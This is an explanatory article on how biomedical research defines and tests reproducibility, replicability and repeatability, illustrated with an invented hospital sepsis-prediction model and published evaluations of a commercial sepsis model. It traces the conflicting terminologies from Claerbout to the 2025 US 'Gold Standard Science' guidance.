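# Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability in biomedical research

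## What repeating a study involves

Reproducibility is the idea that a scientific result should hold up when someone repeats the work. In biomedical research, that work may be a laboratory measurement, a clinical trial, a study of hospital records or a computer model that predicts illness. Researchers repeat it to catch mistakes and to learn whether the result came from chance or from something particular to one place. The main terms for this are reproducibility, replicability and repeatability, which different fields define in different and sometimes opposite ways. In 2016, Steven Goodman, Daniele Fanelli and John Ioannidis proposed distinguishing between the reproducibility of a study's methods, of its results and of its conclusions.

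Behind the vocabulary lies a practical fact. A study has parts, and whoever repeats it keeps some of them and changes others.

### The parts of a study

In an invented example, Northside Hospital wants early warning of sepsis, a reaction to infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Its data team collects the records of 20,000 hospital stays and builds a model, a program that turns a patient's age, pulse, temperature and blood results into a risk score from 0 to 100. The team uses 16,000 of the stays as the training set, the records from which the program works out how much weight to give each input. It holds back the other 4,000 as the test set, to measure how well the finished model does on patients whose records were not used to build it. No patient should appear in both sets, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting prediction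 models.

In the test set, 120 patients developed sepsis and 3,880 did not. The team reports an AUC (area under the curve, also called the c statistic) of 0.80. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. There are 120 × 3,880 = 465,600 possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score in about 372,000 of them. The team concludes that the model is accurate enough to trigger alerts on the wards.

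Eight parts of this study can stay or change in a repeat:

- the question, which is whether routine records can warn of sepsis before it begins
- the patients, meaning the people who stayed at Northside in a certain period
- the measurements, from the thermometer reading to the rule for deciding who had sepsis
- the data set, the table of values left once the team has dropped unusable records
- the analysis, including the model, the code and the choice of AUC as the yardstick
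- the numerical result, 0.80
- the conclusion, that the model is fit for use
- the team that does the work

Patil and Leek (2019) divide a study into more parts. Their software, described in *Visualizing Scientific Replication with scifigure*, draws a study as a column of icons, one for each part. The full list in RDocumentation's *sci_figure* has eleven parts, with separate entries for the analysis plan, the code and the analyst. In what Patil and Leek call a reproducible study, only the analyst changes. In their replicable study, the experimenter, data, analyst, code, estimate and claim all change, while the population, question, hypothesis, design and analysis plan stay the same. The software can also mark a part as "unobserved". If Northside never reports how it handled patients with missing blood tests, for example, nobody can tell whether a repeat kept that part or changed it.

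Part of a study can also change while its name stays the same. Two research groups recently studied the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, a commercial model used in hundreds of US hospitals, and both called their definition of sepsis Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) required signs of infection plus a rise of at least two points in a full organ-failure score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter bedside score instead. The two definitions may not identify the same patients.

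Repeating a study can reveal different things depending on which part changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* summarises a survey by Omar Gómez, Natalia Juristo and Sira Vegas that describes what each kind of change tests. When the site, experimenters, apparatus, measures and kind of population all stay the same, the repeat tests whether the original result was due to chance in sampling. Changing the site, experimenters or apparatus tests whether the result depended on something particular to the original setup. Changing the measures shows whether the finding depends on how researchers measured it, and changing the population shows how far it extends.

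### Five things "we reproduced it" could mean

Suppose five teams each announce that they have reproduced Northside's result. They could have done quite different things.

| What the team did | What it kept | What it changed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reran the code | Question, patients, measurements, data set, analysis | At most the team | The AUC, digit for digit |
| Measured the same blood sample again | The sample and the laboratory procedure | The reading | Two readings of one substance |
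| Analysed the data differently | Question, patients, measurements, data set | The analysis | The AUC, or whatever figure replaces it |
| Studied new patients | Question, measurement rules, analysis | Patients and data set | Two AUCs, allowing for chance |
| Drew the same conclusion | The question | Possibly everything else | Two judgements |

Rerunning the code can mean running the finished model again or training it again. In the first case, a second analyst runs the script with the stored test set and the finished model, and should get the same AUC to the last digit. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) treats such bit-for-bit agreement as a fair expectation of a recomputation, though not of a new study. Training often involves random numbers, which are determined by a starting number called the random seed. With the same seed and the same software,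 a second training run can match the first exactly. With another seed, the model comes out slightly different, and its AUC might be 0.79 or 0.81. Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020), in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, point out that when a programmer sets no seed, the system often uses the date or time without notifying the user. Two honest reruns can also disagree because default settings can differ between versions of the same software library.

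Measuring a blood sample again tests how consistent the laboratory's analyser is, without using the model. For example, a technician might measure lactate, one of the model's inputs, at 2.1 millimoles per litre and get 2.2 from the same tube a few minutes later. Inconsistent readings would make the model's scores inconsistent too, but repeating the measurement doesn't show whether high scores go with sepsis.

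Changing the analysis can change the result substantially. The Epic model issues a new score every 15 minutes, so an analyst has to decide which scores count. Tuttle and colleagues tried two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. When they took one score per stay (the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay), the AUC was 0.86. When they checked the scores hour by hour against what happened in the following eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. They note that the two analyses estimate different quantities, so the lower figure is not a failed attempt to obtain the higher one. A team that changes only the analysis may therefore change the question without meaning to. Tuttle and colleagues also argue that the per-stay figure overstates the model's performance, because it chooses a sepsis patient's score using knowledge of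 when the sepsis began, and because patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, leaving less time for a false alarm.

Many people take reproducing a medical result to mean studying new patients. Such a study requires collecting new records, at Northside or elsewhere, and scoring them with the same model. The new AUC will almost never be exactly 0.80, so somebody has to judge whether it is close enough.

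Two teams may reach the same conclusion from different numbers, or different conclusions from the same numbers. In the per-stay analysis, the Epic model had an AUC of 0.86, and at the alert threshold that Tuttle and colleagues used, it gave about six false alerts for every true one. From these figures, one reader could reasonably conclude that the model separates sick from healthy patients well, and another that nurses would soon ignore it.

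### Chance, and the terms for measuring it

Suppose a second hospital runs Northside's model on 4,000 of its own patients, 120 of whom develop sepsis, and gets an AUC of 0.77. Is that the same result?

Sampling error is the difference between a sample's figure and the whole population's figure that is due only to which patients happened to be in the sample. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, derive a formula for the standard error of an AUC from the number of patients, the share of them who fall ill and the AUC itself. For Northside's test set it gives about 0.02, and four times as many patients would halve that. The second hospital's AUC has a similar standard error, so the standard error of the difference between the two is about 0.02 × √2, or 0.028,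 and chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.03.

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here 0.76 to 0.84. If researchers computed such intervals in a great many studies, and the assumptions behind them held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that 95% of repeats will produce estimates inside this particular interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that, for two equally precise studies of the same quantity, the chance that one study's interval contains the other's estimate is 83%.

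Sometimes results differ by more than chance can explain. Wong and colleagues tested the Epic model in four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital stays, and the AUC ranged from 0.82 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.83) to 0.92 (0.92 to 0.93). Samples that large leave little room for sampling error, so the sites must have differed in their patients, their practices, or the model itself, which each site had tuned on its own past records.

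The other terms are easiest to explain with a study that compares two groups. Suppose Northside now runs a trial in which staff see the alerts for only a random half of patients. In each half, 200 patients develop sepsis, and those with visible alerts get antibiotics 28 minutes sooner on average. The size of this difference, 28 minutes, is the effect size. With a standard error of 10 minutes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 48 minutes.

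The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the alerts made no difference and every other assumption of the analysis held. Here it is about 0.005. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A p-value is not the probability that the alerts are useless, and subtracting it from 1 does not give the chance that a repeat will succeed, though people believe both. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

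Statistical power is the probability, before a study starts, that it will reach significance if an effect of a stated size is real. If the alerts save 28 minutes, a trial like Northside's has 80% power. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two trials with this power will both reach significance only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and that in 32% of cases only one will. Roughly one pair in three would therefore appear to conflict, even though the effect is real and nobody made a mistake. For this reason, Buzbas, Devezer and Baumgaertner (2023) argue in *The logical structure of experiments lays the foundation* that researchers should account for sampling error before they dismiss a result as false or suspect malpractice.

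### Passing one test and failing another

The five repeats change different parts of a study, so they can give different results. An outside analyst reruns Northside's script and gets exactly 0.80. A hospital at the other end of the country tries the model on 4,000 of its own patients and gets 0.68. Each estimate has a standard error of little more than 0.02, so the gap of 0.12 is much too large to be due to chance. The analyst can truthfully report that the result was reproduced, while the hospital can truthfully report that it was not.

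The successful rerun does not even show that 0.80 was right for Northside. If the script had wrongly labelled every patient who moved to another ward as free of sepsis, the rerun would have repeated the error and returned the same figure. Beam and colleagues make the general point that a study can be reproducible, in the sense that a rerun succeeds, without being correct.

A study's result can also hold up in new patients when nobody is able to rerun the original analysis. The National Academies list four questions behind such repeats: whether the data and analysis are clear enough to check, whether they support the result when checked, whether the result appears again in the same setting, and whether it appears in a wider range of settings. That order is sensible, but research does not always follow it. Tuttle and colleagues cannot release their patient records because of restrictions from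 the board that reviews research on patients, so outsiders cannot recompute the AUCs of 0.86 and 0.62. Outsiders can look for the same drop in other hospitals, and Wong and colleagues had in effect already done so. In all four of their health systems, the AUC was lower when they judged individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon than when they judged whole stays. But it fell by only 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.24 in the study by Tuttle and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the horizons and the tuning of the model differed, but on this evidence the AUC also drops in other hospitals, by a smaller amount.

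## Finding out which definition a text uses

The analyst reran Northside's script, while the distant hospital tried the model on its own patients. Some fields call the rerun a reproduction and the new study a replication, others do the reverse, and many use the two words interchangeably. Before judging a claim that a result is reproducible, a reader has to find out which convention the author follows.

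### How the words came to contradict each other

Scientists wrote of reproducible results long before they had computers. The narrower sense, rerunning an analysis, dates from about 1990 and the work of the geophysicist Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford. Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992), in *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, describe documents with buttons in the figure captions. When a reader presses a button, the computer runs the original programs on the original data and redraws the figure. To check a whole document, someone gives one command to delete the reproducible figures and another to rebuild them, then checks that they have all come back. This takes no scientific judgement, and they write that "a clerk can do it". In one of the group's progress reports, somewhat more than half of the 246 illustrations were reproducible. Most of the others were line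 drawings, and some came from the group's parallel computer or from other sites. The group called a figure "nonreproducible" if a reader could not rebuild it, even if the figure was correct.

Claerbout's group needed only one term because nobody expected to record the same seismic waves twice, but epidemiologists needed two. In *Reproducible Epidemiologic Research* (2006), Roger Peng, Francesca Dominici and Scott Zeger used "replication" for independent investigators confirming a finding with their own data, methods, laboratories and instruments. But a large study of air pollution and health, for example, takes years and a great deal of money, and some studies depend on an event, such as an outbreak, that will not recur. They therefore proposed a lower standard that researchers could meet, "reproducibility", which requires releasing the data sets and software so that others can verify the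 findings and try different analyses. Peng made the same case for computational science in 2011, placing reproducible research on a spectrum that ends in full replication. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* had already used the same pair of terms in a 2007 statement, whose authors included Steven Goodman.

In a 2009 paper for a machine-learning workshop, Chris Drummond used the words the other way round. He took reproducing a result to mean getting it again after changing something, and replicating it to mean getting it again with nothing changed, which he thought hardly worth doing. Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang brought his usage into microbiology a year later. In a 2015 Language Log post, *Replicability vs. reproducibility*, the linguist Mark Liberman traces the confusion to Drummond's paper. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, largely agrees and calls the swap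 arbitrary.

Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, disputes that Drummond's reversed usage was arbitrary. Analytical chemists already used "reproducibility" for the agreement between results from different laboratories, so in Plesser's view Drummond was trying to bring computing into line with experimental science. Barba's own catalogue also includes an earlier case from 1991, in which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright proposed "replicability" for doing the same experiment again and "reproducibility" for doing a new one. Drummond probably spread the reversed usage, but he was not the first to propose it.

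The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, officially adopted the reversed usage in 2016, when it defined badges for papers whose results others had checked. "Results Replicated" meant that a different team had obtained the result with the authors' materials, such as their code, and "Results Reproduced" meant that a different team had obtained it with independently developed materials. ACM cited the international vocabulary of measurement science as its source, but Barba points out that this vocabulary has no entry for replicability. She adds that a rerun could just as well count as "reproducibility" in the measurement sense, since the person and the computer change while the object of study stays the same.

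Four years later, ACM swapped the two definitions. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the National Information Standards Organization had advised ACM to match the usage of other sciences. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep their old meaning, and ACM did not change the documents that carry them. So a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 certifies the same check as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021. A badge's version number or date shows which definition applies.

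Other official bodies had sided with Peng. In 2015 a subcommittee of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) defined reproducibility as a researcher's ability to duplicate the results of an earlier study using the original investigator's materials. It used "replicability" for new evidence from new experiments. The National Academies followed in 2019 with definitions meant to serve every discipline. They distinguished the two terms by whether a question about a result can be answered with the original data or requires new data. The original data are enough to answer whether others can check the result and whether it survives the check. New data are needed to find out whether it appears again in the same setting and in wider ones. The National Academies define reproducibility as "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", with the same computational steps, methods, code and conditions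 of analysis. They define replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. If the new study concerns a different population or context and still agrees, they call the result generalisable.

These definitions are broad. Reproducibility covers both of the first two questions, so a study can qualify either when its authors release everything needed for a rerun or when somebody carries out the rerun. Northside could meet the first condition on the day it published its code and records, even if nobody used them. For replicability, the original investigators may do the new study themselves, in the same laboratory, and the methods may be the same or different.

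### Where the biomedical fields fall

Barba sorted the publications she had read into three groups:

- Group A makes no distinction between the two words.
- Group B1 follows Claerbout and Peng. To reproduce is to rerun the original analysis on the original data, and to replicate is to reach the same finding with new data.
- Group B2 reverses this. To replicate is to get the result again with the original materials, and to reproduce is to get it independently.

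She placed economics and political science in A, because writers in those fields tend to use "replication" for everything. She put epidemiology, clinical studies, internal medicine and biomedical research in general in B1. Microbiology and immunology were in B2, along with computer science, as ACM had not yet changed its definitions.

The B2 entry for laboratory biology rests largely on the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), whose 2016 recommendations dealt mainly with mouse models and antibodies. FASEB defined replicability as the ability to duplicate a prior result using the same source materials and methodologies, and applied the word only to a specific experiment, not a whole study. It defined reproducibility as the ability to get similar or nearly identical results using comparable materials and methodologies. This distinction is natural for a biologist,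 because repeating an experiment with antibody from the same batch tests less than repeating it with antibody from another supplier.

When Language Log's *Replicate vs. reproduce (or vice versa?)* presented Barba's catalogue in 2018, a reader signing as "mgh" objected that her classification of biomedical research contradicted her own text. Barba had written that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, gave no terminology on its website and did not particularly distinguish reproducibility from replication, which fits the description of group A. The reader also argued that the NIH did have a meaning in mind, namely different scientists getting the same result from the same experimental design. Another commenter, a biomedical scientist, recognised two uses of "reproduce" in the field, recalculating a figure from the original data and doing the experiment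 again. He would not have expected "replicate" for either.

The first part of the objection is hard to rebut because it relies only on Barba's own text. Her B1 label fits the epidemiologists and clinical journals she quotes. But she chose works she happened to have read, without special criteria, so her catalogue cannot show what most biomedical researchers mean by the terms. A fair summary is that biomedicine contains all three groups, with the NIH of 2018 in A, epidemiology in B1 and much laboratory biology in B2.

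Laboratory scientists also use the noun "replicate" in a sense that fits none of these definitions. If a technician takes blood from five mice and runs each sample three times, the fifteen readings include three replicates per mouse. The sample size is still five, as one of the commenters noted. The extra readings show how consistent the test is, but not how much mice differ. Results reported "in triplicate" may therefore come from an experiment that was done only once.

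### New definitions in 2025 and 2026

Although ACM adopted the opposing definitions in 2020, three influential sets of definitions published in 2025 conflict with one another.

Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, identified 50 methods for measuring reproducibility in 49 large projects and 97 methodological papers. Following FASEB, they define reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies. They call a study replicable if its design, conduct, analysis and reporting would let a third party repeat it and assess its findings. By this definition, Northside's study could be replicable even if nobody had tried to replicate it, and it would remain replicable if ten hospitals tried and none got the same result. Heyard and colleagues also let the meaning of reproducibility depend on the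 field. Repeating a whole study may amount to rerunning its analysis when researchers work with existing data, but in a clinical trial it means recruiting new patients.

In December 2025, the Center for Open Science, an American organisation that has run several large replication projects, published *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability*. It reserves "reproducibility" for asking the same question with the same data and the same analysis. "Robustness" means using the same data with a justifiable alternative analysis, and "replicability" means using independent data. The organisation admits that it added to the confusion by calling some of its own projects "Reproducibility Projects" when they collected new data and so tested replicability.

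The Center for Open Science then adopted "repeatability" as an umbrella term for all three checks, which conflicts with other uses of the word. In measurement science, repeatability is the agreement between readings taken over a short time with the same operator, instrument, place and procedure, as with Northside's two lactate readings from one tube. ACM also uses the word for a team that repeats its own work. Under the Center's definition, a study by an unconnected team on new patients in another country also tests repeatability, even though almost everything has changed.

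In May 2025, the White House executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* directed US federal agencies to ensure that their science has nine qualities, the first of which is that it be "reproducible". The order has a section of definitions but does not define that word. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) defined it a month later. According to OSTP (2025), reproducibility means that independent researchers can test a hypothesis by several methods and consistently reach the same conclusion about it. Replicability means that someone who repeats a study with the same methods, under the same conditions, gets the same result. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), published in August as the agency's response to the order, repeats both definitions almost word for word.

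This resembles group B2, except that OSTP separates the two terms by whether the method is new, and the National Academies by whether the data are new. The analyst who got exactly 0.80 from Northside's script showed that the result was reproducible under the National Academies' definitions, but at most replicable under OSTP's. For OSTP, reproducibility would require other researchers to test by several methods whether routine records can warn of sepsis, which a single study seldom does. *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, a memo to federal agencies from seven researchers (Lupia, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), does not discuss the definitions, but its advice suits OSTP's definition of reproducibility. It recommends applying the nine qualities mainly to findings on which different kinds of good study converge, and less to individual studies. Its example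 is the link between smoking and lung cancer, which rests on studies that might each fall short of the standard alone.

Agencies have not kept strictly to OSTP's wording. The U.S. Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* narrows replicability to performing the same analysis and getting the same results. The US health department's *Implementing Gold Standard Science* (2025) gives quite different activities as examples of reproducibility. One is the Food and Drug Administration's practice of typically requiring more than one clinical study before it approves a new drug. Another is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's data-sharing policy, which lets outsiders repeat an analysis on the same data. NSF's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2025) lists "reproducible" as a requirement without defining it, although an NSF subcommittee had defined it ten years before.

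In April 2026, NIH (2026) announced a Replication and Reproducibility Initiative and reminded applicants what it expects of them, again without defining either word. The announcement cites National Academies publications from 2019 and 2025 as evidence that more work is needed. The 2019 link probably leads to the report on reproducibility and replicability, whose definitions disagree with those in NIH's own plan from eight months before the announcement.

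### A translation table

The terms each body uses for four kinds of repeat are as follows. A dash means that the body has no separate word for the case or that its definition does not settle which word applies.

| Body | Same data and code | Same data, other analysis | New data, same method | New data, other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claerbout and Karrenbach | reproducibility | – | – | – |
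| Peng, 2006 and 2011 | reproducibility | – | replication | replication |
| NSF subcommittee, 2015 | reproducibility | – | replicability | replicability |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replicability | – | – | reproducibility |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproducibility | – | – | replicability |
| FASEB, 2016 | replicability | – | replicability with the same materials, reproducibility with comparable ones | reproducibility, if the methods are comparable |
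| National Academies, 2019 | reproducibility | – | replicability | replicability |
| Heyard and colleagues, 2025 | reproducibility in fields that use existing data, otherwise partial replication | partial replication | reproducibility | – |
| Center for Open Science, 2025 | reproducibility | robustness | replicability | replicability |
| OSTP and NIH, 2025 | replicability | reproducibility | replicability | reproducibility |

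The ACM rows have gaps because ACM defines its terms by the team and the experimental setup, with little reference to whether the data are new. The OSTP entries for existing data are partly inferred from its guidance, which encourages researchers to deposit data and code both for "exact replication" and for reproducibility through "diverse methodological approaches". This implies that a rerun is exact replication and that a different analysis falls under reproducibility.

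The second column matters most in medicine, because only the Center for Open Science has a separate word for analyzing the same data in a different way. Tuttle and colleagues did this when they scored the same hospital stays in two ways and got AUCs of 0.86 and 0.62. A reader who sees "we reproduced the finding in the original data" therefore cannot assume that the second team used the first team's analysis.

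### Four questions for an unclear text

Many papers define neither "reproducibility" nor "replicability", and their references don't reliably show which definition they use. Barba found both conventions in a single 2012 article by LeVeque and colleagues. It is safer to ignore the word and check what the researchers did.

The first thing to find out is whose data the repeat used. A repeat that uses the original data can show that the calculation was right or that the result holds under another analysis, but not that the result appears in other patients. Phrases such as "secondary analysis" and "publicly available data set" point to old data, while a recruitment period or a new ethics approval points to new data. Some cases fall in between. For example, a team might use Northside's records for the following year, which are new data from the same hospital and thermometers.

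It also matters whether the second team runs the original code or writes its own. Running the original script repeats any mistake in it, while writing a new program from the published description tests whether that description is complete and may expose the mistake. Even specialists blur this difference. Plesser cites a paper by Patil, Peng and Leek that defines reproducibility as a new analyst using the original code, but then says that a group that had to write new code "reproduced" the results.

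FASEB's definition of reproducibility mentions an independent group, whereas the National Academies accept a replication by the same people in the same laboratory. The difference matters because the original investigators know details they never wrote down, so their success in repeating their own study is weaker evidence that the published description is sufficient than an independent group's success would be.

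The last thing to check is the standard of agreement. There are many to choose from, and Heyard and colleagues identified 50 metrics. If the second hospital gets an AUC of 0.77 against Northside's 0.80, one author may report success because the difference could be due to chance, while another may report failure because the hospital had set 0.80 as its minimum. If a text reports only "successfully reproduced", readers don't have enough information to decide between these conclusions.

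The abstract of *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* (Cobey, Fehlmann and colleagues, 2023) shows why the questions are worth asking. The paper reviews attempts, published in 2018 and 2019, to repeat earlier research in economics, education, psychology, health sciences and biomedicine. Its abstract reports that 95 of 177 studies (53.7%) "reproduced", which a reader could easily take to mean that about half of findings hold up in new data.

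The abstract does not specify whose data the studies used. The full paper classes 35 of the 177 as "data studies", for example re-analyses of previous data. If these were the only ones to reuse old data, the overall success rate of 53.7% (95 of 177) is compatible with a rate among the other 142 studies of anywhere from 42%, if all 35 data studies succeeded, to 67%, if none did. The abstract also does not specify whose code the teams ran. It mentions that the reviewers recorded contact between the teams but gives no result; in the paper, 117 of the studies had no shared authors and reported no contact with the original team. The abstract does state that success followed "the definition used by the author of each study", so the 53.7% is the share of studies that their own authors judged successful, by standards that varied. Cobey and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

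The abstract of *Reproducible Epidemiologic Research* is clearer, but a hurried reader could still misread it. Peng and his colleagues write that they "evaluate the reproducibility of current epidemiologic research". A reader used to the terms of FASEB or of Heyard and colleagues would expect an estimate of how many findings hold up in new studies. Answering the four questions rules out that reading. The data are the original data sets and the code is the original software, both of which authors should make available. The team is anyone who wants to verify the findings. The abstract sets no standard of agreement and does not need one, because it uses "reproducibility" to mean that the materials are available. Epidemiologic studies could all be reproducible in this sense even if many of their findings failed to hold in new groups of patients.

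### One vocabulary, or terms with labels

Liberman thinks that scientists should reject the later reversal of the terms, because "reproducible research" has had its computational meaning since about 1990 and the contrast with replication dates from 2006 at the latest. With a shared vocabulary, reviewers could add up studies without first working out which definitions each one uses, and a badge or a grant condition would mean the same thing everywhere. Barba thought that any agreement would have to begin with ACM and FASEB, and doubted that they would change their definitions. ACM did so within about two years, which shows that a determined standards body can change a profession's usage.

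The events of 2025 make general agreement on the definitions seem unlikely. OSTP could have used the National Academies' definitions but chose others, and new work still follows the FASEB tradition. Even complete agreement today would leave decades of older papers unchanged. Ordinary English does not make the distinction either, so people will keep guessing wrong. One of Liberman's readers remarked that a replica sounds more exact than a reproduction, which makes Drummond's usage more intuitive, and Liberman conceded the point.

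Plesser therefore favours adding a label to a single word, as Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis did in 2016 with methods, results and inferential reproducibility. Even a reader new to the scheme can make a reasonable guess from the label about what someone repeated or compared. But others use different labels. Victoria Stodden distinguishes empirical, computational and statistical reproducibility, and the economist Daniel Hamermesh distinguishes pure, statistical and scientific replication. Writers can also use the same label differently. Plesser counts a new analysis of the same data with different software under results reproducibility, but Heyard and colleagues equate results reproducibility with their own "reproducibility", which in most clinical research requires new data.

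On balance, labelled terms are better for readers because misunderstanding them leads to smaller errors. A reader who misunderstands "results reproducibility" gets a detail wrong, but assuming the wrong convention for "reproducibility" may mean mistaking a rerun for a new study. With either solution, authors still need to follow Barba's advice and define their terms every time, ideally by stating in a sentence what stayed the same and what changed.

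Ron Kenett and Galit Shmueli, in *Clarifying the terminology that describes scientific reproducibility* (2015), suggest asking what a study's findings generalise to. The exact rerun of Northside's model supports claims only about the 4,000 stays in the test set. A good result in next year's patients would support using the model at Northside. The 0.68 at the distant hospital suggests that the original accuracy does not carry over there, whatever its staff call the test. Kenett and Shmueli's question is the most useful one for a doctor deciding whether to rely on a result, but the original calculation still needs checking.

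## Separating methods, results and conclusions: the analysis of Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis

In *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2016), Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis reviewed the definitions used across the sciences and looked for ways to avoid the misunderstanding that arises when people treat "reproducible" as a synonym for "true". Their short article has more than 700 citations. Goodman had already presented much of the reasoning in a 2015 workshop talk, which the National Academies' *Statistical Challenges in Assessing and Fostering the Reproducibility of Scientific Results* (2016) summarises at length.

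In his talk, Goodman described how C. Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis tried to confirm 53 landmark preclinical experiments (laboratory and animal work that precedes human trials) and succeeded with only six. When an attempt failed, they contacted the original researchers, exchanged materials and sometimes repeated the work in the original laboratory. Begley's team redid one experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The lead scientist then told Begley that the original group had done it six times and got the result once. Goodman admired this persistence but pointed out that testing whether a phenomenon exists at all goes beyond replication. "Reproducibility" can refer to this kind of investigation or, as the NSF subcommittee used it, to a simple rerun, so a reader who learns only that a finding was "not reproducible" can't tell whether a script gave a different number or 50 experiments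 failed.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

Goodman and colleagues replaced the single word with three terms:

- Methods reproducibility means that the authors give enough detail about their procedures and data for someone to repeat the same procedures exactly, whether or not anyone does so.
- Results reproducibility means that an independent study, with procedures matched as closely as possible to the original, obtains the same results.
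- Inferential reproducibility means that scientists draw qualitatively similar conclusions from an independent replication or from a reanalysis of the original study.

Northside would meet the first definition by publishing its records, code and rule for deciding who had sepsis. It would meet the second if another hospital followed the same procedures with its own patients and got an AUC of about 0.80. It would meet the third if people who repeated or reanalysed the study also concluded that the model is fit for use on the wards.

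Each definition contains a phrase that needs interpretation, which for methods reproducibility is "enough detail". Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017), a summary of the article, gives the example of a laboratory test on cells. The machine, its calibration and the day of the test can affect some groups of cells and not others, yet publications seldom report such things and other investigators don't always ask. In his talk, Goodman listed signs that a study is well enough documented, such as shared code and data, a registered plan and adherence to a reporting guideline. A study could show all these signs and still omit an important calibration detail because the researchers didn't know it mattered.

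The phrases "as closely as possible" and "the same results" make results reproducibility difficult to assess. A second hospital can copy Northside's code but not its patients or the habits of its nurses. Some fields have terms for different degrees of closeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a direct replication follows the original study closely to verify its result, while a conceptual replication deliberately changes important features to test the underlying idea. Goodman said in 2015 that biomedicine had no such terms. Some animal researchers have since adopted them, as in *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* (2020), a review of experiments on laboratory mice. As for "the same results", Goodman asked in his talk for the same evidence "with the same strength", which is stricter than an effect in the same direction but still sets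 no numerical limit.

### Why people disagree about a conclusion

The definition of inferential reproducibility does not specify whose conclusion counts. The original authors, the second team, a regulator and the field as a whole may draw different conclusions even when they accept every number. Scientifically Sound cites the debate that followed the replication of 100 psychology studies, in which scientists disagreed about what the same findings meant.

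One cause is that people start from different beliefs. Reading notes on *What Does Research Reproducibility Mean?* record the authors' point that a claim of extrasensory perception needs far more evidence than an ordinary claim, because it is so implausible to begin with. Valen Johnson, a statistician who spoke at the same workshop as Goodman, gave the rule for combining belief with evidence:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

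The prior odds are the odds that someone gives a claim before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two teams see the same data, with a Bayes factor of 10. The first team thought the claim as likely true as false, so its odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. The second team had put the odds at 1:99, so its odds rise to 10:99, a probability of 9%. The first team now believes the claim and the second does not, although both reasoned correctly from the same data.

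People also set different standards of evidence. Johnson wanted researchers to call a result significant only if its p-value was 0.005 or less, instead of the usual 0.05. A trial with a p-value of 0.02 would support its treatment by the usual standard but not by his.

Incomplete reporting can also lead readers to different conclusions. Suppose Northside's trial of the sepsis alerts had measured 20 unrelated outcomes, and the alerts affected none of them. The chance that at least one outcome would still reach significance at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone who has read only about a single significant outcome may be impressed by it, but a reader who knows about all 20 will give it little weight.

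Goodman pointed out that many epidemiological and clinical studies report a significant finding and conclude only that it deserves further study. He thought this could be entirely proper. But such a limited conclusion gives a second team little to agree or disagree with, so a very cautious study can count as inferentially reproducible almost automatically.

### Why fields have different standards

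In his talk, Goodman also explained why a definition that suits one science may not suit another. Physicists can often reduce measurement error by building a better instrument. Researchers who study people have less control over error, and Goodman said that they cannot deal with it simply by enlarging the sample. A larger sample does reduce sampling error, so he presumably meant other kinds. If Northside records sepsis badly, for example, adding more records won't correct the error. A medical replication may therefore differ widely from the original figure for reasons that would be unusual in physics.

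Fields also differ in how tightly a hypothesis determines the experiment. A psychologist can test whether patriotic symbols influence voting in many ways, perhaps with flags in one study and anthems in another. A researcher looking for the dose of aspirin that prevents heart attacks has far fewer options, because changing the dose or the outcome changes the question. A very different experiment can therefore be a meaningful replication in psychology, while a comparable change in medicine would produce a different study.

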